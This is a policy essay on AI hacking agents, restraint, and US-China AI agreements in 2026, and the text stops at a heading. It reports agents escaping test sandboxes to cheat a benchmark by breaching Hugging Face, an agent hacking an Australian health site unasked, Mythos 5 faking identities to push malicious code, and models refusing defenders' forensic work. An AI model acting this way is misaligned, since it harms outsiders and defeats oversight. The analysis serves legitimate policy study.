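Gal Tal-Hochberg, who runs the security company Beacon Security, told CSO Online that when doing damage becomes very cheap, people with no standing or resources can do it. The article concludes that the American focus on China hides a larger danger from criminals, ransomware gangs and proxy groups that no government controls. Tal-Hochberg sells protection against such people and offered no cases, but by the end of 2026 some cases existed that could be used to test the claim.

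AI adds more to what small attackers can do than to what a state intelligence service can do. CyberScoop mentions an Ethiopian hacker who used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, against 14 American companies, and criminals have used agents to steal login tokens. A Chinese intelligence service could have broken into those 14 companies with its own staff, but a lone hacker without AI might have managed to attack only one.

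By contrast, few confirmed break-ins followed the PHP flaws of October, even though attackers had good models and free tools. Wide access to AI evidently doesn't turn every serious flaw into a disaster, at least while the exploit remains as hard to get working as that one was.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the largest case and the hardest to interpret. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. That is roughly a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output, as estimated by South Korea's central bank, although thieves can rarely spend all they steal. No known Chinese or American operation of 2026 caused a comparable financial loss.

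But the theft is weak evidence that the spread of AI made this possible. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews. The difference from earlier thefts was that Binance had connected its own AI tool to something valuable, and the hackers hijacked it. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. North Korea's hackers were very good at robbing exchanges before they had any help from AI. They stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, before agents could do most of an intrusion.

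Great powers also use these widely available tools. The hackers suspected of breaching FBI and CIA networks reportedly used ARTEX, which is free to anyone. States also benefit from using common tools because they don't reveal who is using them.

The claim therefore holds for the number of victims and, in 2026, for money lost, but not for the kind of harm that worries military planners. No criminal group is known to have spent five years hidden in American water and power networks, and criminals would have little reason to, since they wouldn't profit from waiting for a war. The controls on China also do little about the criminals. The new chip rule covers North Korea but would not have stopped the Binance theft, which depended on deceiving people and on a tool the company had installed itself.

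## The case for and against restraint in building hacking agents

Governments can do little about a hacking tool once it is public, so anyone who wants to limit such tools has to persuade the people who build them to hold back. Builders can hold back in several ways, and an objection to one way often doesn't hold for another.

### What restraint could mean

Hardly anyone with influence in Washington proposes complete restraint, which would mean not building hacking agents at all. David Krueger's warning about the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project comes close to proposing it, and the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development in general.

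A government could also build agents but keep them on a test range. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, says every agent should go through this stage. Senior officials would certify an agent only after tests on a closed, simulated network, and would explain their decision to congressional committees.

The same article proposes limits on the autonomy and targets of agents in use. Operators would monitor each agent live, keep tamper-proof records and be able to shut it down. They would attack only where the benefit clearly outweighed the risk. These proposals are for companies that hack criminals under the August memorandum, but they would suit the military too. Cyber Command's Reid Novotny accepts such a limit in principle, having promised never to release a tool without a human in the loop.

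AI companies can withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or slow down work on the next one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the whole industry to slow down, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rendall and colleagues want the American government to work on AI safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

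### The agent incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the case for restraint rested mostly on predictions. Then several AI developers and a government institute disclosed that their agents had attacked outsiders.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent read program files and settings and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only aggregated figures, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian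 government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion. In November the government promised to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

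The most damaging incident began in July, when OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and went looking for the test's answers. They broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data from developers around the world, including Chinese ones. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the units that process data sets for the site, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that they took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, and that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

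OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents that could not complete their tasks had begun leaving requests where other agents would find them. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that an unauthorised user had gained administrator access to part of its research systems, and shut that part down. Its investigation traced the breach to its own agents. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

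METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI systems, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

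The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. The institute had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capability. In ten runs, agents targeted real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm.

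In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible, which probably encouraged the agents to look for other ways to complete it. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in runs where it had everything it needed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of attempts, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

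Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model's written reasoning often treated its targets as simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that everything was simulated does not fully explain the attacks. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to it.

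On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, starting in April, because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Two of the victims had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The confirmed harm was small, but the Medicare case may still be the most troubling because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, publicised a similar but trivial case. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to get its user into a class and removed another customer from the waiting list. A ban on building hacking agents would have covered neither case, since an agent that is good with computers can break into some of them even if it wasn't built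 for hacking.

### Agents that exceed their orders

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", systems that could run operations on their own with the skill of a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly of an intelligence agency. According to Just Security's summary, the institute warns that operators could lose control of such agents if the agents pursue the wrong goal, an adversary takes them over, or several agents fail together. Within two months, OpenAI's agents had pursued a goal nobody intended and had helped one another do it.

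People who want to build these agents can reply that the tests were unusual and that the remedy is better containment. The developers' safeguards were off and monitoring was limited, and both are easy to change. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

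That is a good reply for products sold to the public but a poor one for weapons. A military hacking agent has to work without filters that block hacking, because they would make it useless. The Army also wants ECHOTRIBBLE to report back as little as possible, which rules out close monitoring. The conditions of the summer's tests were therefore closer to those of a military operation than to those of public ChatGPT use. Järviniemi and colleagues add that monitoring may be harder than it sounds if a model gives invalid justifications for its actions.

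The incidents support limiting hacking agents' autonomy more than banning their development. AISI would not have learned how Mythos 5 behaves without testing it. The fixes it adopted, monitoring during the test and tighter control of internet access, still allow testing.

### Mistakes that look like attacks

Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, investigators might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI, an American company that had agreed two months earlier to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

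States have broken into each other's networks for decades without going to war, which is the best reason to think such a mistake would not start one. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a conference at MIT and Harvard, describes most past cyberattacks as temporary and reversible, which gives victims time to investigate before they respond. Australia set up a task force and promised a law. The US and Chinese governments could also warn each other about an accident if they had a channel for it.

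But Australia waited 83 days for an email even though it is an ally. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, so even an honest warning might arrive after a crisis was over. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. Bahrami and colleagues also expect AI to do damage faster than victims can repair it, and if they are right, past experience is a poor guide.

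The risk is greatest when an agent is in a network that matters in a war, such as one that carries military orders. A rule that keeps agents out of such networks would remove much of the risk without affecting operations against ransomware gangs.

### Captured copies and shared software

An adversary who finds a cyber weapon can copy and use it, as happened with the NSA's EternalBlue. How much an adversary can capture from a hacking agent depends on where the agent's model runs. If the model stays on the operator's servers, the adversary captures only the software that connects it to the target, and ARTEX already provides such software for free. An agent sent into an isolated network has to carry its model with it, so the adversary might capture both.

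The model inside a captured agent may not be of much use to an adversary. A model as large as GLM-5.4 would be hard to copy between devices unnoticed, so a self-copying agent would probably carry a much smaller and weaker one. Chinese hackers also have alternatives. *Anarchy in the AI Arms Race* (Sarin, 2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group linked to the Chinese state, recently used ARTEX to breach a backup application belonging to the American company ConnectWise. A military is more likely to lose the secret exploits its agent carries, which a victim could use against anyone who runs the same software.

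American and Chinese networks run much of the same software, so an agent that strays can also harm the country that sent it. Russia's NotPetya malware hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, the project's users in any country could have installed it.

Supporters of hacking agents can reply that the agents also find flaws in shared software, which their owner can then get repaired. But a government that builds an agent to attack will often prefer to keep the flaws secret, and it could get the same defensive benefit from an agent that can't spread or destroy anything.

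### The rival that does not stop

The most common objection to restraint is that China will not join in. Just Security, while arguing for limits, concedes that America's adversaries will not wait. The campaigns against Taiwan and ConnectWise suggest this is correct, and nothing in China's public statements indicates that its hackers plan to give up AI.

The objection supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. Chinese agents don't make American ones obey orders, and using an American agent to break into a ministry in Beijing doesn't stop a Chinese one from breaking into a hospital in Ohio. The United States would lose something by giving up agents altogether, because it would have to spy and disrupt with slower tools. But the objection doesn't show that it would lose much by testing agents first, keeping records or leaving some targets alone. Those precautions may delay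 each agent by a few weeks, which an attacker can usually tolerate.

### What each side could check

Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of AI's abilities are often far off. A promise not to build hacking agents would be about as hard to verify as any promise between states could be. Other promises leave more visible traces:

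| Form of restraint | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|
| Not building agents | Almost nothing, since the work needs only computers and staff |
| Building but not deploying | Intrusions, when it detects them and can tell who is responsible |
| Limiting autonomy | Very little, because traces rarely show whether a person approved each step |
| Limiting targets | Which of its own systems contain intruders |
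| Withholding release | Whether a model is on sale or free to download |
| Slowing frontier development | New models' abilities, and the size and electricity use of data centres |

Limits on hacking agents are hard to verify because a laboratory can keep its best model to itself and a victim may not notice an intrusion for years. The most promising deal would probably put targets such as power grids off limits, because each state could check compliance by searching its own grid, without inspecting anything abroad.

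Verification also matters less when restraint benefits the country practising it. The US Army gains from an agent that cannot shut down an American water utility, whether or not the PLA takes the same care. Verification matters most for slowing development, because a company or country that slows down alone may lose its position. University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* quotes a commenter who welcomes Anthropic's call for "verifiable coordinated pacing" but considers it difficult to apply unilaterally, and who asks in return for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models.

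### Defenders who need attackers' tools

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI models refused to help because the evidence contained attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. In a statement quoted by The Record, the company complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". OpenAI later gave the company access to models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company's business depends on openly shared models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers did delay its staff's investigation.

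Defenders also learn what to protect by attacking their own systems, and Bahrami and colleagues want the United States to do such testing more aggressively. This is a strong argument for building agents and for giving at least some people access to them. It isn't a reason to send them into foreign networks, because a defender can learn from an agent that never leaves the test range. Testing also carries risks, as the summer's incidents show. The Hugging Face attack, AISI's incident and Anthropic's three incidents all began in tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were.

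The other concern is that agents can act faster than any human team can review. The agents at Hugging Face took about one action every 12 seconds for 60 hours. An organisation facing such agents will need software that responds automatically.

Bahrami and colleagues propose judging an attack by comparing its speed with the speed of recovery. Suppose an attacker disables ten systems a day and the victim restores eight. After 30 days, 60 systems are down, and the total is still growing. If the victim learns to restore ten a day, the number of disabled systems stops growing, even if the attacker is just as fast. A country can therefore improve its position with agents that detect intruders and restore systems, without building offensive ones. Breaking the attacker's servers would also help if the attacker is slow to replace them.

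People can still stop some fast attacks. Mythos 5 could produce fake identities quickly, but it needed a human maintainer's approval and didn't get it. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance, so such approvals are worth keeping, but not as the only safeguard.

### Did Project Glasswing work?

Project Glasswing combines restraint with help for defenders. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used it to give selected technology companies and critical infrastructure operators access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, while keeping the model from the public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 in the same way, by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

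As a way of keeping an ability scarce, it worked for about four months, until the downloadable GLM-5.3 caught up at building browser exploits.

Glasswing's success at improving defence is harder to judge. Participants found thousands of flaws, but that total doesn't show how many users have installed the repairs, or whether an older model would have found most of the same flaws. The programme was four months old when Calif's researchers found the flaws in PHP, so serious flaws evidently remained in some of the most widely used software in the world. Hugging Face's experience in July suggests a related weakness of restricted-access programmes, since nobody can list in advance all the defenders who will need help.

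A fair test of the delay would count the serious flaws that GLM-5.3 can still find in software the participants checked and in similar software they did not. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. If the checked software had far fewer of these flaws, the delay was worthwhile, but if there was little difference, Anthropic mainly kept a useful tool from other defenders.

Glasswing also did not keep the model from all attackers. Just Security cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. If this is accurate, the company withheld the model from the public and foreign governments but not from the US government. American officials may consider that ideal, but it would make it hard to persuade Beijing that the project is defensive.

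### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope that hacking itself could restrain the race. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first, because the winner could dominate everyone else. A threatened power would sabotage its rival's project, and since each side knows this, neither has much to gain from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of escalation starts with spying and covert interference with a model's training, then moves to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the data centre.

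If the leader in a race can expect to be attacked, a government has less reason to cut safety precautions to get ahead. The threat of attack requires only the ability to do damage, not trust or inspections.

But hacking is a poor way to make threats, because a state that shows how it would break into a laboratory also shows the laboratory what to repair. A nuclear power can parade its missiles without that problem. Bahrami and colleagues quote the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, in which it conceded that cyber capabilities held in reserve deter very little by themselves. They also describe what the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma: hackers who want more speed, damage or control usually have to give up some of the others. Sabotaging a training run would require all three, because the attack would have to work before the run finished, do enough damage to matter and avoid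 blacking out a city.

Bahrami and colleagues expect AI agents to loosen these limits, which would make the threat of sabotage more credible. But the country with the best models would also be the best at sabotage, so a policy meant to discourage the race would reward its leader.

Stuxnet is the nearest precedent. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a few months to about two years. Rather than give up, Iran then installed more centrifuges and built up its own hacking forces. From late 2011, its hackers disrupted the websites of American banks. One case can't settle the matter, and the Stuxnet attack was secret, so it was never meant as a public warning.

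Accidents would also be more dangerous if sabotage were expected. On 5 July, OpenAI found an unauthorised administrator in its systems, the kind of trace a foreign saboteur might leave. OpenAI had records that let it trace the administrator to its own tests. During a month of tension over Taiwan, a company without such records might have told the government that China had begun to attack.

Supporters can answer that the last step of escalation is bombing, which needs no secret access, and that a rival only has to believe sabotage is possible. That may be enough to deter one large, visible project in a known data centre, but it would do little to stop several companies from improving their models a few months at a time, which is how AI has advanced so far. In the 2013 race model, teams also take fewer precautions when the lead is smaller, so sabotage that only set the leader back would increase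 the danger.

Deterrence by sabotage might restrain a race to superintelligence, but it would almost certainly intensify the competition in hacking. To make the threat of sabotage believable, each country's hackers would have to gain access to the other's laboratories and power stations in peacetime and keep it. An official who discovered this access, known as pre-positioning, could not tell whether it was part of a plan to stop a dangerous model or a plan for war.

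### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and wanted to keep chip controls, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His immediate proposal was for companies and democracies, but he acknowledged that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China.

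The forecast period ends in September 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. The Hugging Face incident makes the prediction less far-fetched, because about 1,200 agents were involved and many cooperated without anyone telling them to. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them. A swarm that took over the internet would have to find its own computers and keep them running while companies and governments tried to shut it down, and none of the summer's incidents came close to that.

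President Trump immediately rejected the push for a slowdown. On 14 September he called it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

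Trump described the proposal as help for China, while Chinese state media described it as a plan to hold China back. The Chinese view had some basis, because Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to chips while asking for its eventual cooperation, and a slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leading companies, including his own.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, takes Trump's side. Whether that is right depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. Let L be the American lead in months, and suppose that for t months American developers work at a fraction k of their normal speed and Chinese developers at a fraction c of theirs. If both would normally advance at the same rate, the remaining lead is

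L − (c − k) × t.

A four-month US lead would shrink to one month if American developers worked at half speed for six months while Chinese developers kept their normal pace. If Chinese developers slowed to three-quarters of their normal speed because they had fewer new American models to learn from, the lead would shrink to two and a half months. If they slowed to half speed, it wouldn't change. Nobody knows how much they would slow, though the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot in November suggest that they would slow somewhat.

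A smaller American lead in AI hacking leaves defenders less time to fix flaws. A slowdown gives them some of that time back, because all stronger hacking models would arrive later. An American slowdown could therefore help a hospital that is slow to install security updates, even while reducing the American lead.

The companies also face a legal obstacle, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

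Supporting a policy in public is different from agreeing to carry it out, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of more than public support. The suit may still discourage the companies from working out a joint slowdown. Each would then have to decide alone whether to slow down, and would have the most to lose if it did so while the others kept going. A slowdown required by law would largely avoid that problem, but Trump had already made his opposition clear.

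## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no treaty on hacking or AI. They have a few promises their leaders made at summits, some non-binding UN norms, and a September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Only the oldest promise, from 2015, has been followed by a measurable change.

### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of China's army, the PLA, with hacking American companies. A year later, officials disclosed that hackers they believed to be Chinese had copied background files on more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office. In August 2015, a month before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, the *Washington Post* reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over commercial theft. Xi sent a senior security official ahead of him to negotiate.

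On 25 September Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that steals trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputed cases.

The promise left out spying for the state, which both countries wanted to continue. It therefore did not cover the theft of the personnel files and would not have covered the later Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns. Whether a theft broke the promise also depended on the thief's purpose. Chinese state-owned companies build both airliners and fighter jets, so an outsider can hardly tell whether hackers stole an engine design for commercial or military use.

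In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the break-ins it attributed to Chinese groups had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement, so the promise can't have started it. The charges against the five officers may have started it, because they showed that American investigators could name individual hackers. Xi was also fighting corruption in the PLA and reorganising it, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. Some hacking may also have moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect, in which case FireEye missed some break-ins and the real drop was smaller.

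FireEye saw the steepest drop in Chinese intrusions in the summer of 2015, just before the summit, which suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered too. The promise made at the summit may then have kept intrusions low for a while.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies for the Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to lose by annoying Washington. Neither side has formally withdrawn from the agreement.

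### UN norms on critical infrastructure

Also in 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support hacking that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms, and every member endorsed them again in 2021.

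The norms are voluntary, and this one covers damage to infrastructure but not access to it. Volt Typhoon spent years inside American utilities, but no one has shown that it switched anything off. China can therefore deny breaking the norm even if it admits the intrusions. Washington also has reasons to leave access out of the norm. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid.

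Under another of the norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace. This norm matters more now that companies' AI agents have broken into foreign systems by accident. The American government did not violate it in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was breaking into an Australian website, because the government did not know about the attack. It would be harder to excuse a government that learned of such an attack and let it continue.

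In 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on these questions, but the norms are still voluntary.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Official talks on AI go back to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023, as Fudan University notes. That meeting led to the only round of talks under Biden, held in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

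When Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a real step for China, which at a conference in Seoul two months earlier had declined to endorse a document with similar language.

But the statement covers only the final decision. It allows AI to analyse radar data, rank threats and recommend a response, and does not mention hacking the computers that do this. If a president ordered a launch because hackers had corrupted a warning system, the decision would still count as being under human control. The two leaders added no inspections or definitions, and neither side gave up any known weapon or plan.

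### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke in general terms about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention hacking.

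The summit's wider aim was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The difference helped both governments at home, but an agreement about accidents requires the two sides to agree on what their terms mean.

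### Washington, September 2026

The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials discussed how the two countries might tell each other about major AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the main meeting, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Xi told him that AI must stay under human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account of the talks, in which Xi also said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

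The White House published the results late the next day. The two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 26 September, China's foreign ministry described the same two steps in an eight-point list, but wrote "AI" instead of the Trump administration's "SI".

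The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said only that it respected the American wording and was open to discussing the question. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that two governments can give different accounts of the same meeting, even on a very simple point.

Washington and Beijing also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work may prove as useful as the AI channel, since an official who finds an intruder in a military network won't know at first whether AI was involved.

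The agreement set no limits on building or using hacking agents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the most advanced American chips were not part of the talks. On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

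These remarks are compatible with the channel, since two countries can compete hard and still warn each other about accidents. But the remarks make the dialogue's other purpose, exchanging views on risk, harder to achieve, because officials can't say much about a model's risks without saying something about what it can do.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" when the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

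Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in several ways in the same interview, as quoted by The Straits Times:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

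The three versions would have different consequences for hacking. The first would seem to rule out an agent that picks its own targets inside a foreign network. The third would allow one, as long as an officer launched it. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project, which has minimal oversight, would probably be allowed under the third version and prohibited under the first. Under the second, it would depend on whether deleting a few military computers is a "major" action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises a similar question about ordinary weapons, which is whether a commander can approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike.

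So far, the only evidence that China accepted a limit on military AI comes from one American official, Bessent. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi said that the countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said but does not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

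Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a three-way declaration that day, promising a dialogue on nuclear risks but setting no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no agreement on AI in the declaration, though Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

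On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reports that neither government had yet said whether the September channel was working. The suspected Chinese use of ARTEX to breach American agencies had become public the day before Trump's announcement, so the leaders could discuss a current case at the summit.

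### What an incident channel has to settle

The September texts don't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said the word might cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

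A broad definition of what the channel covers would make it useless, because hackers now use AI in so many intrusions that officials would constantly accuse each other of ordinary spying and soon stop answering. If the channel covered only accidents, a victim could not use it, because the victim wouldn't yet know whether the intrusion was an accident. One solution is to have different rules for reporting and asking. A government would report when it learns that an AI system in its territory has entered the other country's networks without orders. The other government could ask about any intrusion that threatens a vital service, whatever the cause. Diplomats would then handle the suspected ARTEX breaches in the usual way, outside the channel, unless the breaches endangered such a service.

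Greer pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it isn't obvious whom to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. In Washington, the likely candidates are the White House, CISA, the NSA and the Pentagon. The NSA would understand the evidence best, but Chinese officials would be reluctant to send it details of what they can detect. China's Ministry of State Security presents the same problem for American officials.

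Past crises give reason to doubt that China would answer a hotline. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. The phone lines worked in both cases, but Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. That kind of delay is more harmful when an AI agent is acting every few seconds.

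In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through centres that already exchanged notices about missile launches. Staff there work around the clock. They pass on written messages, so they don't need authority to negotiate. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but Russian interference continued.

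The hardest question is how a government can show that it did not order an intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, considers an AI hotline a step in the right direction. But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial would provide little assurance because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also deny it.

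### A hypothetical case

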